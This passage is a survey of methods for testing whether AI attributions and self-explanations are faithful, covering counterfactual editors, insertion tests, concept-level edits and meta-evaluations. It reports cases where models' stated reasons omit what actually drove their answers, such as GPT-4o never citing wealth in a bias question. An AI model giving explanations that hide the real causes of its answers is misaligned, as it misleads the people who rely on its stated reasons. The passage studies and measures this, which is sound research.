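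They also found that a test can favour attributions that edit the text the same way it does. They compared the BERT-based attribution with one that deletes each word. The test removed the top-ranked words one at a time, up to 20% of the text, and averaged the classifier's probability for the label. A lower average is better. On film-review sentences, the deletion-based attribution scored better when the test deleted words (0.424 against 0.473), and the BERT-based attribution scored better when the test replaced them with BERT's guesses (0.492 against 0.507).

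An editor is less likely to restore the original word if it also receives the label that the new text should have. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained Google's language model T5 to fill gaps in a text given a label, then searched for small edits that would change a sentiment classifier's prediction on film reviews. The edits amounted to 17.3% of the words on average when the editor received the label in both training and use, and 36.9% when it received the label in neither. The prediction flipped for nearly every review in both cases, so the label mostly affected how much of the text had to change.

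### Attribution against a foil

If an editor pushes the output towards a particular alternative, the attribution should identify the words that favour the actual output over that alternative. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore use Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores, which subtract a word's score for the alternative (the foil) from its score for the actual output (the target).

Suppose a model gives "positive" an output score of 4.0 and "negative" 1.0, and erasing the word "superb" changes these to 2.5 and 2.0. The word's erasure score is 1.5 for the target and −1.0 for the foil, so its contrastive score is 2.5. Suppose also that erasing a word from the instruction "Answer with one label" lowers both outputs by 1.0. That word scores 1.0 for each label, so its contrastive score is zero, because it helps the model to produce some label but does not affect which one.

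Gradient-times-input works the same way. For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first scale the target scores and the foil scores to the same overall size. The gradient norm is the size of the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word favours the target or the foil.

Yin and Neubig checked contrastive scores against grammar. In "Katherine can't help herself", "Katherine" should determine the choice between "herself" and "himself". Across 12 kinds of sentence like this, contrastive scores matched the grammatically decisive word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. But a model might choose "herself" for some other reason, so agreement with grammar is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

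### Masking more words until the label flips

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test needs an editor that can fill any set of gaps. They trained three, from the language models Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B. Each training example consisted of a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked at random, followed by the text's label, a special marker and the original text. The editor therefore learned to reconstruct a text from its label and the unmasked tokens.

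The test itself runs as follows.

1. The explained model classifies a text, and the label with the second-highest score becomes the foil.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the foil.
3. The tester masks the top 10% and gives the editor the masked text along with the foil label.
4. The explained model classifies the editor's version. If the label has not flipped, the tester masks the top 20% and tries again, then 30%, 40% and 50%.

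In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", 10% of the words is about one word. If the attribution ranks "superb" first, the editor receives the rest of the sentence and the label "negative", and might fill the gap with "dull". If the classifier then labels the new sentence "negative", the text scores 10%. A text that still has its original label after 50% of its words are replaced scores 50%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh regard the attribution with the lowest average score as the most faithful.

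They ran the test on two versions of Gemma-2b. One had extra training on each classification task, called fine-tuning. The other was the general-purpose, instruction-tuned version, which they used as it came. The texts were 200 examples from each of three datasets: SST-2 has short extracts from film reviews, IMDB has whole reviews, and AG-News has news stories on four topics. Here are the average percentages of tokens masked with the smallest editor, where lower is better:

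| Attribution | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
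| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 |

With the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm and erasure did much better than random choice on both sets of film reviews. On SST-2, the editor flipped 67.5% of labels when it rewrote the words with the highest gradient norms, 56.5% with words chosen by erasure and 22.5% with random words. With integrated gradients it flipped 18.5%, only eight texts fewer than with random words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated integrated gradients with just five steps between the baseline and the input, so a finer approximation might have done better.

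The gaps are smaller with the instruction-tuned model. On SST-2, the best method was erasure, which beat random choice by four points, whereas the gradient norm had beaten it by 11 points with the fine-tuned model. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random choice, and random choice had the lowest average with both Pythia editors. The differences there are too small to show that the attributions are worse than random, but they also give no reason to use one.

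### How natural the rewritten texts were

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used an editor to avoid out-of-distribution inputs. To check that it worked, they measured how improbable each text was under the model being explained. They counted a rewritten text as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the original texts.

For the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, with words selected by gradient norm, the rate of out-of-distribution texts was 1.4% for the smallest editor, 2.6% for Pythia-2.8B and 8.3% for GPT-J. Erasing the same words gave 19.9%, and replacing them with an unknown-word token gave 97.5%. With words selected by KernelSHAP, the rate was 81.4% for erasure and only 1.7% for the smallest editor. A deletion test would therefore have damaged the text far more for KernelSHAP than for the gradient norm.

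The fine-tuned model's rates on SST-2 were below 4% for every kind of replacement, including unknown-word tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to damaged text. But a sentence full of unknown-word tokens is plainly abnormal, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning removes some of the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such text. The low rates may therefore mean only that the fine-tuned model detects abnormal text poorly.

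They also ranked the attributions separately for each way of replacing words. With the instruction-tuned model, the three editors produced similar rankings, while erasure and the special tokens produced rankings that agreed poorly with one another. The agreement among the editors suggests that the result doesn't depend on which editor is used. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, because all three editors learned from the same kind of examples and could share a bias.

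### Whether fewer rewritten words mean a more faithful attribution

An editor that receives the foil label can fill any gap with words that favor that label. Suppose an attribution ranks the second "is" highest in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The editor could replace it with "isn't", and the label might flip after this single change. The attribution would then get the best possible result, even if "is" had contributed nothing to the original prediction.

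Whether this is a mistake depends on what the attribution is meant to measure. The word "is" matters if importance means that a different word in its position could change the verdict, but not if it means that the word itself was evidence for the verdict. The gradient norm measures how strongly the output responds to changes in a word's vector, which is close to the first meaning. Integrated gradients measures how much the actual word contributes compared with a baseline, which is closer to the second. The gradient norm's good results may therefore come partly from its similarity to the test, much as the BERT-based attribution did well when BERT made the edits.

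Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related difficulty, which arises when the explained model relies on shortcuts. In an example from Ross and colleagues, an editor changed the rating at the end of a film review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to "negative" although the rest of the review was still full of praise. If an attribution had ranked "7/10" first, this flip would be good evidence for it. But an editor could also write a low rating into a gap left by some unimportant word, and the resulting flip would count as evidence for the attribution that chose that word.

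The random baseline roughly indicates how much the editor can achieve without an attribution. A tester could also run the editor on the same gaps with the original label. Any flips in that run would come from the rewriting itself, since the editor would not be steered toward a different verdict.

Many texts have several smallest edits, so even a faithful attribution may not lead to a unique one. Ross and colleagues compared their editor's changes to 76 film reviews with those made by people. Both sets of edits flipped the classifier's label and were of similar size, yet the editor altered only about 30% of the words that people altered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that when language models write edited texts to explain their own answers, flip rates and edit sizes do not show whether the edits changed the parts of the input that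 mattered to the decision.

### How the 50% limit hides failures

Counting a failure as 50% gives it the same score as a success on the last attempt. Here is an invented example with two attributions and five texts, showing the share of tokens masked when the label flipped:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Average with failures as 50% | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
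| Attribution A | 10% | 10% | failed | failed | failed | 34% | 2 of 5 |
| Attribution B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 34% | 5 of 5 |

The averages are equal, although attribution A failed on most of the texts. Its true average would be 58% if its three failures had needed 90% masking, and it would have no meaningful average if no amount of rewriting could have flipped them.

Something similar happened in the published results. For the instruction-tuned model on IMDB, the average was nearly the same when the smallest editor rewrote random words (45.4%) as when GPT-J did (45.8%), even though the smallest editor flipped 30.0% of the labels and GPT-J flipped 55.5%.

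The limit also affects what the main SST-2 result means. For the gradient norm, 32.5% of texts failed and counted as 50%, so the successful texts must have averaged (33.5 − 0.325 × 50) / 0.675, or about 25.6% masking. The same calculation gives 26.0% for random choice and 26.8% for integrated gradients. Successful edits therefore needed about the same amount of masking with all three methods, and the gradient norm's advantage on SST-2 is that the editor succeeded three times as often. On IMDB, the gradient norm led to more successes and also to less masking among them, 23.4% against 31.5% for random choice. These averages cover different texts for each method, so they can't replace the flip rate as a measure.

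This arithmetic also shows an error in the published figures for GPT-J and the instruction-tuned model on AG-News. Integrated gradients has an average of 38.6% and a flip rate of 12%. If the 88% of texts that didn't flip count as 50% and the rest as at least 10%, the average can't be lower than 45.2%, so at least one of the two published numbers must be wrong.

Reporting the share of labels flipped at each level from 10% to 50% would be more informative. In the invented example, attribution A would flip 40% at every level, while attribution B would flip none at 20%, 60% at 30% and 100% at 40%. This would show that A flips only some of the labels but does so at the lowest level, while B needs higher levels to flip them all.

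### Stronger editors and newer models

The result of a test depends heavily on the editor. For the instruction-tuned model on IMDB, GPT-J flipped more labels by rewriting random words (55.5%) than the smallest editor did when guided by any attribution (38.5% at most). Flip rates are therefore comparable only between attributions that used the same editor. McAleese and Keane found that large language models wrote natural-sounding edits that often failed to change a BERT classifier's label. Older methods that substitute words using the classifier's gradients succeeded more often.

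More recent work has combined attributions with much larger editors, though for a different purpose. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) aims to produce good counterfactual texts and uses editors of up to 70 billion parameters. When an edit fails to flip the label, the editor gets feedback, such as a list of the words that an attribution ranks highest, and tries again. With this kind of feedback, the two larger editors flipped more than 99% of IMDB reviews.

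Wang and colleagues also tested feedback that listed the wrong words. With their smallest editor, 96.8% of IMDB reviews flipped when the feedback listed the words SHAP ranked highest, and 97.0% flipped when it listed either the lowest-ranked words or random ones. Across all their datasets and attribution methods, listing the highest-ranked words instead of the lowest-ranked ones raised the flip rate by only about 1% on average, though it also led to 11% fewer edits. One likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the editors often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. An editor with that much freedom can flip nearly any label, so a flip is weak evidence of the attribution's quality. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editors could fill only the masked positions, so the outcome still depended on the attribution.

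The models explained in all this work are small and dated. Ye and colleagues used RoBERTa, and Wang and colleagues explained BERT and RoBERTa with editors hundreds of times larger. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Gemma-2b, which was already small when Google released it in 2024, and only for classification. The gradient-based attributions also require access to a model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models.

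For closed models, researchers can ask the model for both an attribution and a counterfactual edit. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares the two for models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The edits often changed features that the attributions had ranked as less important. Agreement was low for ChatGPT-5, lower still for Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6, but agreement on individual tokens was weak for all three. When the two explanations conflict, a tester has to edit the features listed in each and run the model again to find out which is wrong.

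## Checking whether a stated reason names what changed the answer

An attribution scores every word, so a tester can edit the top-ranked words and see how the answer changes. A free-text reason has no scores and usually mentions only a few parts of the input. Researchers therefore tend to work in the opposite order, first finding a change to the input that alters the answer and then checking whether the model's stated reason mentions it.

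### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple version of this check in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They insert a word or short phrase into an input and run the model again to get a new label and explanation. If the label changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the insertion, they count it as unfaithful.

In one example, the input describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and the model has to judge whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It answers "neutral", meaning the statement may or may not be true. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the answer to "contradiction". That is sensible, because the suit is black, but the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

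Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5 that they had trained to give both labels and explanations. They trained another copy of T5 as an editor to find good insertions, much as Ross and colleagues had done. The editor received a label different from the model's original answer and proposed four insertions at each of four random places in the text. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs.

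They used three datasets. e-SNLI has pairs of sentences like the ones about the suit, CoS-E has common-sense questions with three possible answers, and ComVE has pairs of sentences of which one violates common sense. Here are the results, in percent, for a system in which one network writes an explanation and another reads it before choosing the label:

| Dataset | Texts where the editor changed the label | Of those, explanation omits the insertion | Omissions as a share of all texts | The same share with random insertions added |
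|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 49.6 | 52.7 | 26.2 | 35.6 |
| CoS-E | 53.8 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 59.0 |
| ComVE | 48.4 | 76.5 | 37.0 | 48.7 |

The CoS-E figure, 46.38% before rounding, is the trained editor's highest on any dataset. Atanasova and colleagues also tested systems in which a single network produced both the label and the explanation, and systems that generated the explanation to fit a given label. No arrangement was consistently more faithful than the others.

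A program searched the explanations for the exact inserted words, so it could have missed paraphrases. One of the researchers read 800 cases and found no paraphrases.

### What the omission rate leaves out

The editor failed to change the label for about 46% of the CoS-E texts, so the test can't show whether the explanations of those texts are faithful. The editor may have missed words that would have changed the label. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that a low success rate could count as evidence of faithfulness, but only if the editor is good at finding such words.

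The rate also depends on how many insertions the tester tries. The editor makes up to 16 per text, and a single omission makes the text count as a failure. Trying more insertions can only raise the total, as the last column of the table shows. The 46.38% is therefore the share of texts for which this search found a failure, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithful explanations.

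An explanation might also omit the inserted word because the word made the model give more weight to another part of the text, which the explanation correctly names. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare and argue that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway, since the answer would not have changed without it. This standard is hard to meet because an answer may depend on many words in this way, and a short explanation can't list them all.

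Atanasova and colleagues designed a second test that builds a new input from the explanation alone, without an insertion, and checks whether the model gives the same label. For example, a model answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences about people outside a building, and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given the new input "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model answered that the second sentence did follow from the first, contradicting its explanation. Failures occurred in 8% to 10% of e-SNLI texts and 23% to 40% of ComVE texts. However, the test relies on the fixed patterns of explanations in e-SNLI, where fewer than half of the texts could supply a new input, and they found no way to apply it to CoS-E.

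*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two further defects of the insertion test. An explanation that repeats the whole input always mentions the inserted word, so it always passes, even though it doesn't show what mattered. The test also considers only whether the label changes, not how much the probabilities change. With two labels, an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

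### Correlating mentions with the size of the shift

Siegel and colleagues fix both defects by asking whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than uninfluential ones. They measure an insertion's influence by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after:

shift = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over all labels y. In one example, Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, judges whether the horses pulling a carriage are scrawny. Its probabilities are 0.1% for "entailment", 75.0% for "neutral" and 23.6% for "contradiction". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" changes them to 0.1%, 4.9% and 94.4%. The shift is half of 0 + 0.701 + 0.708, or about 0.70. The new explanation, that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, mentions the inserted word.

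The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the explanations mention only the first two words. The average shift is 0.50 for the mentioned words and 0.05 for the others. For a yes/no variable, the correlation is

r = (0.50 − 0.05) / s × √(q(1 − q))

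where s is the standard deviation of the shifts, about 0.238, and q is the share of words mentioned, 0.5. This gives r = 0.94. Other patterns of mentions do worse:

| Explanations | Shift 0.6 | Shift 0.4 | Shift 0.1 | Shift 0 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the two influential words | yes | yes | no | no | 0.94 |
| Mention one influential word and one other | yes | no | yes | no | 0.31 |
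| Repeat the whole input | yes | yes | yes | yes | undefined |

Repeating the input no longer gives a high score, because the correlation is undefined when every explanation mentions the word. The best possible score for these four shifts is 0.94 rather than 1, since a yes/no mention can't show that one word mattered more than another. This maximum depends on the spread of the shifts, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare exactly.

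Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 with random adjectives and adverbs, and kept the 20% of insertions that a chat model judged most sensible. They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which has similar questions but longer human-written explanations for the model to imitate. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Explanations that omit a word that changed the label | Correlation |
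|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The model's ECQA explanations are the most faithful by the omission rate but the least faithful by the correlation. They repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

Both tests only check whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so an explanation that uses the word nonsensically gets full credit and one that uses a synonym gets none. They also insert only single adjectives and adverbs, so a good score is weak evidence of whether explanations would mention an influential noun or a whole clause.

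### Long explanations and larger models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground near someone entering a building, and had to judge whether this implied the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the word "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the man was sweeping in the original text too.

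They also tried a simpler score that correlates mentions with whether the label flipped, ignoring the size of the shift. It needs no probabilities, so testers can use it on closed models. Across all their settings, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlation, while the insertion test's score accounted for 9%. The correlational test therefore differs from the insertion test mainly because it counts mentions of words that had no effect. Measuring the shift precisely adds little, at least for random insertions, most of which barely move the probabilities.

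The correlation is also flawed, because it favours short explanations when influential words are rare. In an invented example, a wordy model's explanations include 80% of the words that flip the label and 20% of those that don't, while a concise model's include 50% and 2%.

| | Correlation if half of insertions flip the label | Correlation if 1% of insertions flip the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy model | 0.60 | 0.15 |
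| Concise model | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The models' explanations are equally informative in both columns, but the models' ranking reverses. When only 1% of insertions matter, the wordy model mentions far more irrelevant words than relevant ones. That rate is close to the one measured on ComVE, where only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's label. Qwen's correlations were higher when the prompt asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones.

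Siegel and colleagues propose an alternative, F-AUROC, which treats each mention of a word in an explanation as a guess that the word flipped the label. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths and, for each length, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, and it ranges from 0.5, when mentions carry no information, to 1. The wordy model in the example would get 0.80 and the concise one 0.74, regardless of how rare the influential words were. A single model that could write both kinds of explanation on request would get 0.84.

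Within each family of models, larger ones had higher F-AUROC scores, and every measure rose with accuracy on the tasks. Siegel and colleagues caution that these were ordinary common-sense tasks, where the reason people find plausible is often the one a good model uses. The result may not hold when the true reason is one people would disapprove of, such as an applicant's race. A model trained to do well on the test could also learn to fill its explanations with adjectives and adverbs, the only kinds of word the testers insert.

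### Changing a whole concept

Many of the reasons people care about, such as the quality of a restaurant's food or an applicant's gender, don't depend on one word. CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews from Abraham and colleagues, was an early attempt to test explanations based on such concepts. The explanations it tests are numerical estimates rather than sentences, but the dataset shows how to measure a concept's effect.

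Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 real reviews and paid people to rewrite each one so that the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned, while everything else stayed the same. Including the originals, this produced 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

Running a classifier on both versions of a review gives the effect of the change on that classifier. The table compares the average effect of turning an aspect from bad to good on human ratings and on the ratings of a BERT classifier, in stars out of five:

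| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The classifier gives service more weight than people do. A faithful explanation of the classifier should therefore put the effect of service near 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes what readers think.

Abraham and colleagues score an explanation by comparing its estimate with the actual change in the classifier's probabilities for each pair of reviews. They use three distances: Euclidean distance, difference in magnitude, and cosine distance, which measures only direction. Suppose there are two labels and their probabilities change by −0.40 and +0.40. An estimate of −0.10 and +0.10 has the right direction but is too small, so its cosine distance is 0 and its Euclidean distance is 0.42. An estimate of +0.40 and −0.40 has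 the right size but the wrong direction, so its difference in magnitude is 0 and its cosine distance is 2, the maximum.

Most of the explanation methods tested did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review with the same combination of aspects as the edited text, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. For a review with good food and rude service, it would estimate the effect of better service by finding someone else's review with good food and good service. No method did clearly better, though INLP, which removes a concept from the network's internal representation of the text, matched the baseline on the direction of the effect. The comparison was not quite even, because the baseline was given predictions of all four aspects and the change to estimate, while several of the other methods were given neither.

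### Generating pairs from a causal model

The people who rewrote the reviews had to imagine what a diner would have written after a different meal, so their texts only approximate the true counterfactual. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building an artificial world in which the counterfactual follows from explicit rules. Its three datasets contain personal statements from job applicants, posts about medical symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, and the texts average more than 300 words.

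Each dataset starts with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each concept depends on others and on random noise. In the dataset of job applicants, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality.

1. The researchers draw random noise and calculate the value of every concept.
2. They give these values to GPT-4o, along with a persona (such as the applicant's hobbies and motives) and a template taken from a real text, and GPT-4o writes the statement.
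3. They change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, and recalculate every concept that depends on the one they changed.
4. GPT-4o writes the second statement from the new values. It runs without random sampling in both cases, so the differences come only from the changed concepts.

In the third step, "effect" means something different than it does in CEBaB, where the other aspects stay fixed. If changing an applicant's gender also changes the education in the statement, the measured effect of gender includes the model's response to education, so a screening model that ignored gender could still show an effect of gender. This measure is right for studying how a change in the world would affect decisions, but someone asking whether a model discriminates by gender usually wants to know what happens when everything else in the statement stays the same.

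Toker and colleagues use the same kind of error measure as CEBaB and add a score called order-faithfulness, for explanations whose numbers are on an arbitrary scale. Suppose that changing an applicant's education lowers the probability of "qualified" by 0.30 and changing the age lowers it by 0.10. An explanation that estimates these drops at 0.09 and 0.03 makes both far too small but ranks them correctly. The score is the share of pairs of changes, across all labels, that the explanation puts in the right order. Random guessing would score about half.

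Of the eight explanation methods tested on five models, the best one finds the most similar existing text that has the new value of the concept, measuring similarity with a network trained on the same prediction task. On average, its error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. It did much better on DeBERTa-v3, a classifier trained on the task (0.16 and 0.88), than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). A method that uses a language model to write the edited text had an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

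Earlier researchers had found the opposite on CEBaB, where texts written by a language model beat matched texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the edits people make, which CEBaB rewards. If so, a method's rank depends partly on who or what wrote the reference texts. LIBERTy has a similar weakness, since all of its texts come from GPT-4o, one of the models the methods have to explain.

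The pairs can also show how much a model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 respond less to race, gender and age than models trained on the datasets, and think safety training is the likely reason. Their figures for job applicants support this conclusion. When gender changed, GPT-4o's label probabilities changed by a total of 0.208, compared with 0.361 to 0.432 for the trained models. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o's response to race was 0.724, the largest of the five models and larger than the true effect of 0.484.

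### Comparing measured effects with stated reasons

Matton and colleagues test the reasons that a model writes itself by editing whole concepts in the question. In the example of the two nursing candidates described earlier, they changed one concept in one question. Their full method does this for every concept in a set of questions and compares two numbers for each concept.

One measure is the causal effect. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with each one removed or replaced. The model being explained answers every version 50 times. The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions of answers, which is zero when they are the same. For example, if an edit moves the answers from an even split to 80% and 20%, the effect is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

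The other number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts. A question may have only three or four concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pulls the estimates for each question towards the pattern in the whole dataset.

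One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as an option. Each cell gives the causal effect, followed by the rate at which explanations cite the concept:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
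|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. All three models almost always chose "undetermined" for the original question, and the GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the edit removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that the mention of social status had triggered a trained refusal to judge, which the explanations left out.

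The single score doesn't show all of this. GPT-3.5 gets 0.72 even though its explanations almost never cite wealth, which had the second-largest effect. Claude's three effects all round to 0.03, so its score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) reflects the pooling across questions and negligible differences between the effects.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. These are the overall scores with their 90% intervals:

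| Model | Social bias | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily be chance. It is therefore weak evidence against the finding that larger models are more faithful. The tasks also differ, because the social bias questions encourage models to leave out the reason for an answer. The kind of omission matters as well as the number. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of safety training.

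The medical results show that omissions also occur outside sensitive subjects. One question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food and fluids in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of its explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

This method relies on GPT-4o to find the concepts, edit them cleanly and interpret the explanations, and Matton and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a question gives a person's name and gender, removing only the gender may not change the answer, because the name still reveals the person's gender. The measured effect of gender would then be near zero, and an explanation that correctly cited gender would look unfaithful.

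### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests all measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the process that led to the answer, but the tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

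They support the argument by running eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples each. Results varied widely between tests. On e-SNLI, for example, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the tests check explanations written after the answer and others check reasoning written before it. The 65% comes from a test that inserts words and checks explanations written afterwards, and the 1% from a test that suggests a wrong answer to the model and checks whether its reasoning mentions the influence. A model could well pass one of these tests and fail the other.

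Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that needs no edits. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. If "blue" strongly influences the answer but not the wording of the explanation, the score falls. They say that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's internal workings. It also doesn't assess what the explanation means, and an explanation can draw on the right words while making a false claim about them.

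Siegel and colleagues reply that when an edit changes the output, it shows that the model's reasoning depends on the edited text in that context, so it is fair to test whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One well-known method tried to identify what a model treats as true from its internal activity, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

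Much of this dispute is about how much passing the test proves. Parcalabescu and Frank agree that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, so their view implies that a clear failure, such as GPT-4o's failure to mention wealth, is evidence of unfaithfulness. As with the film review, passing supports only a claim about what the answer depends on, not about how the network arrived at it.

### Testing the tests on models with known differences

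One way to test these measures is to apply them to explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by changing what a model takes to be true. Suppose one copy of a model receives the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

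A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava counted how often measures did this on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. Random scores would be right half the time. They mostly changed the model's information by adding text to the prompt, and used prepared explanations so that each one stated the relevant fact.

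None of the seven measures tested beat chance (50%) by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks how much the answer changes, was right between 50.9% and 60.9% of the time. It significantly beat chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP was right between 34.5% and 89.8% of the time. The random-word version of the insertion test scored exactly zero in all eight combinations. A measure that relies on a separate observer's predictions never exceeded 8%.

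The zeros probably come from ties. The insertion test gives a pass or fail, and a prepared sentence about Rihanna's profession is unlikely to contain a random adjective that the tester has just inserted. Both explanations in a pair then get the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. If they had counted it as half a success, the insertion test would have scored about 50%. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but nothing suggests that it rates the wrong ones higher. The setup also departs from the test's design, in which the model writes a new explanation after each insertion.

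Ties also complicate the finding that graded scores work better than pass/fail ones. One test replaces the model's written reasoning with dots. Its success rate on fact-checking rose from 0.8% to 82.4% when Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in probability instead of whether the answer changed. Much of that rise must come from breaking ties, though 82.4% is also far above chance. The graded test's success didn't carry over to Gemma, where it was right only 28.0% of the time.

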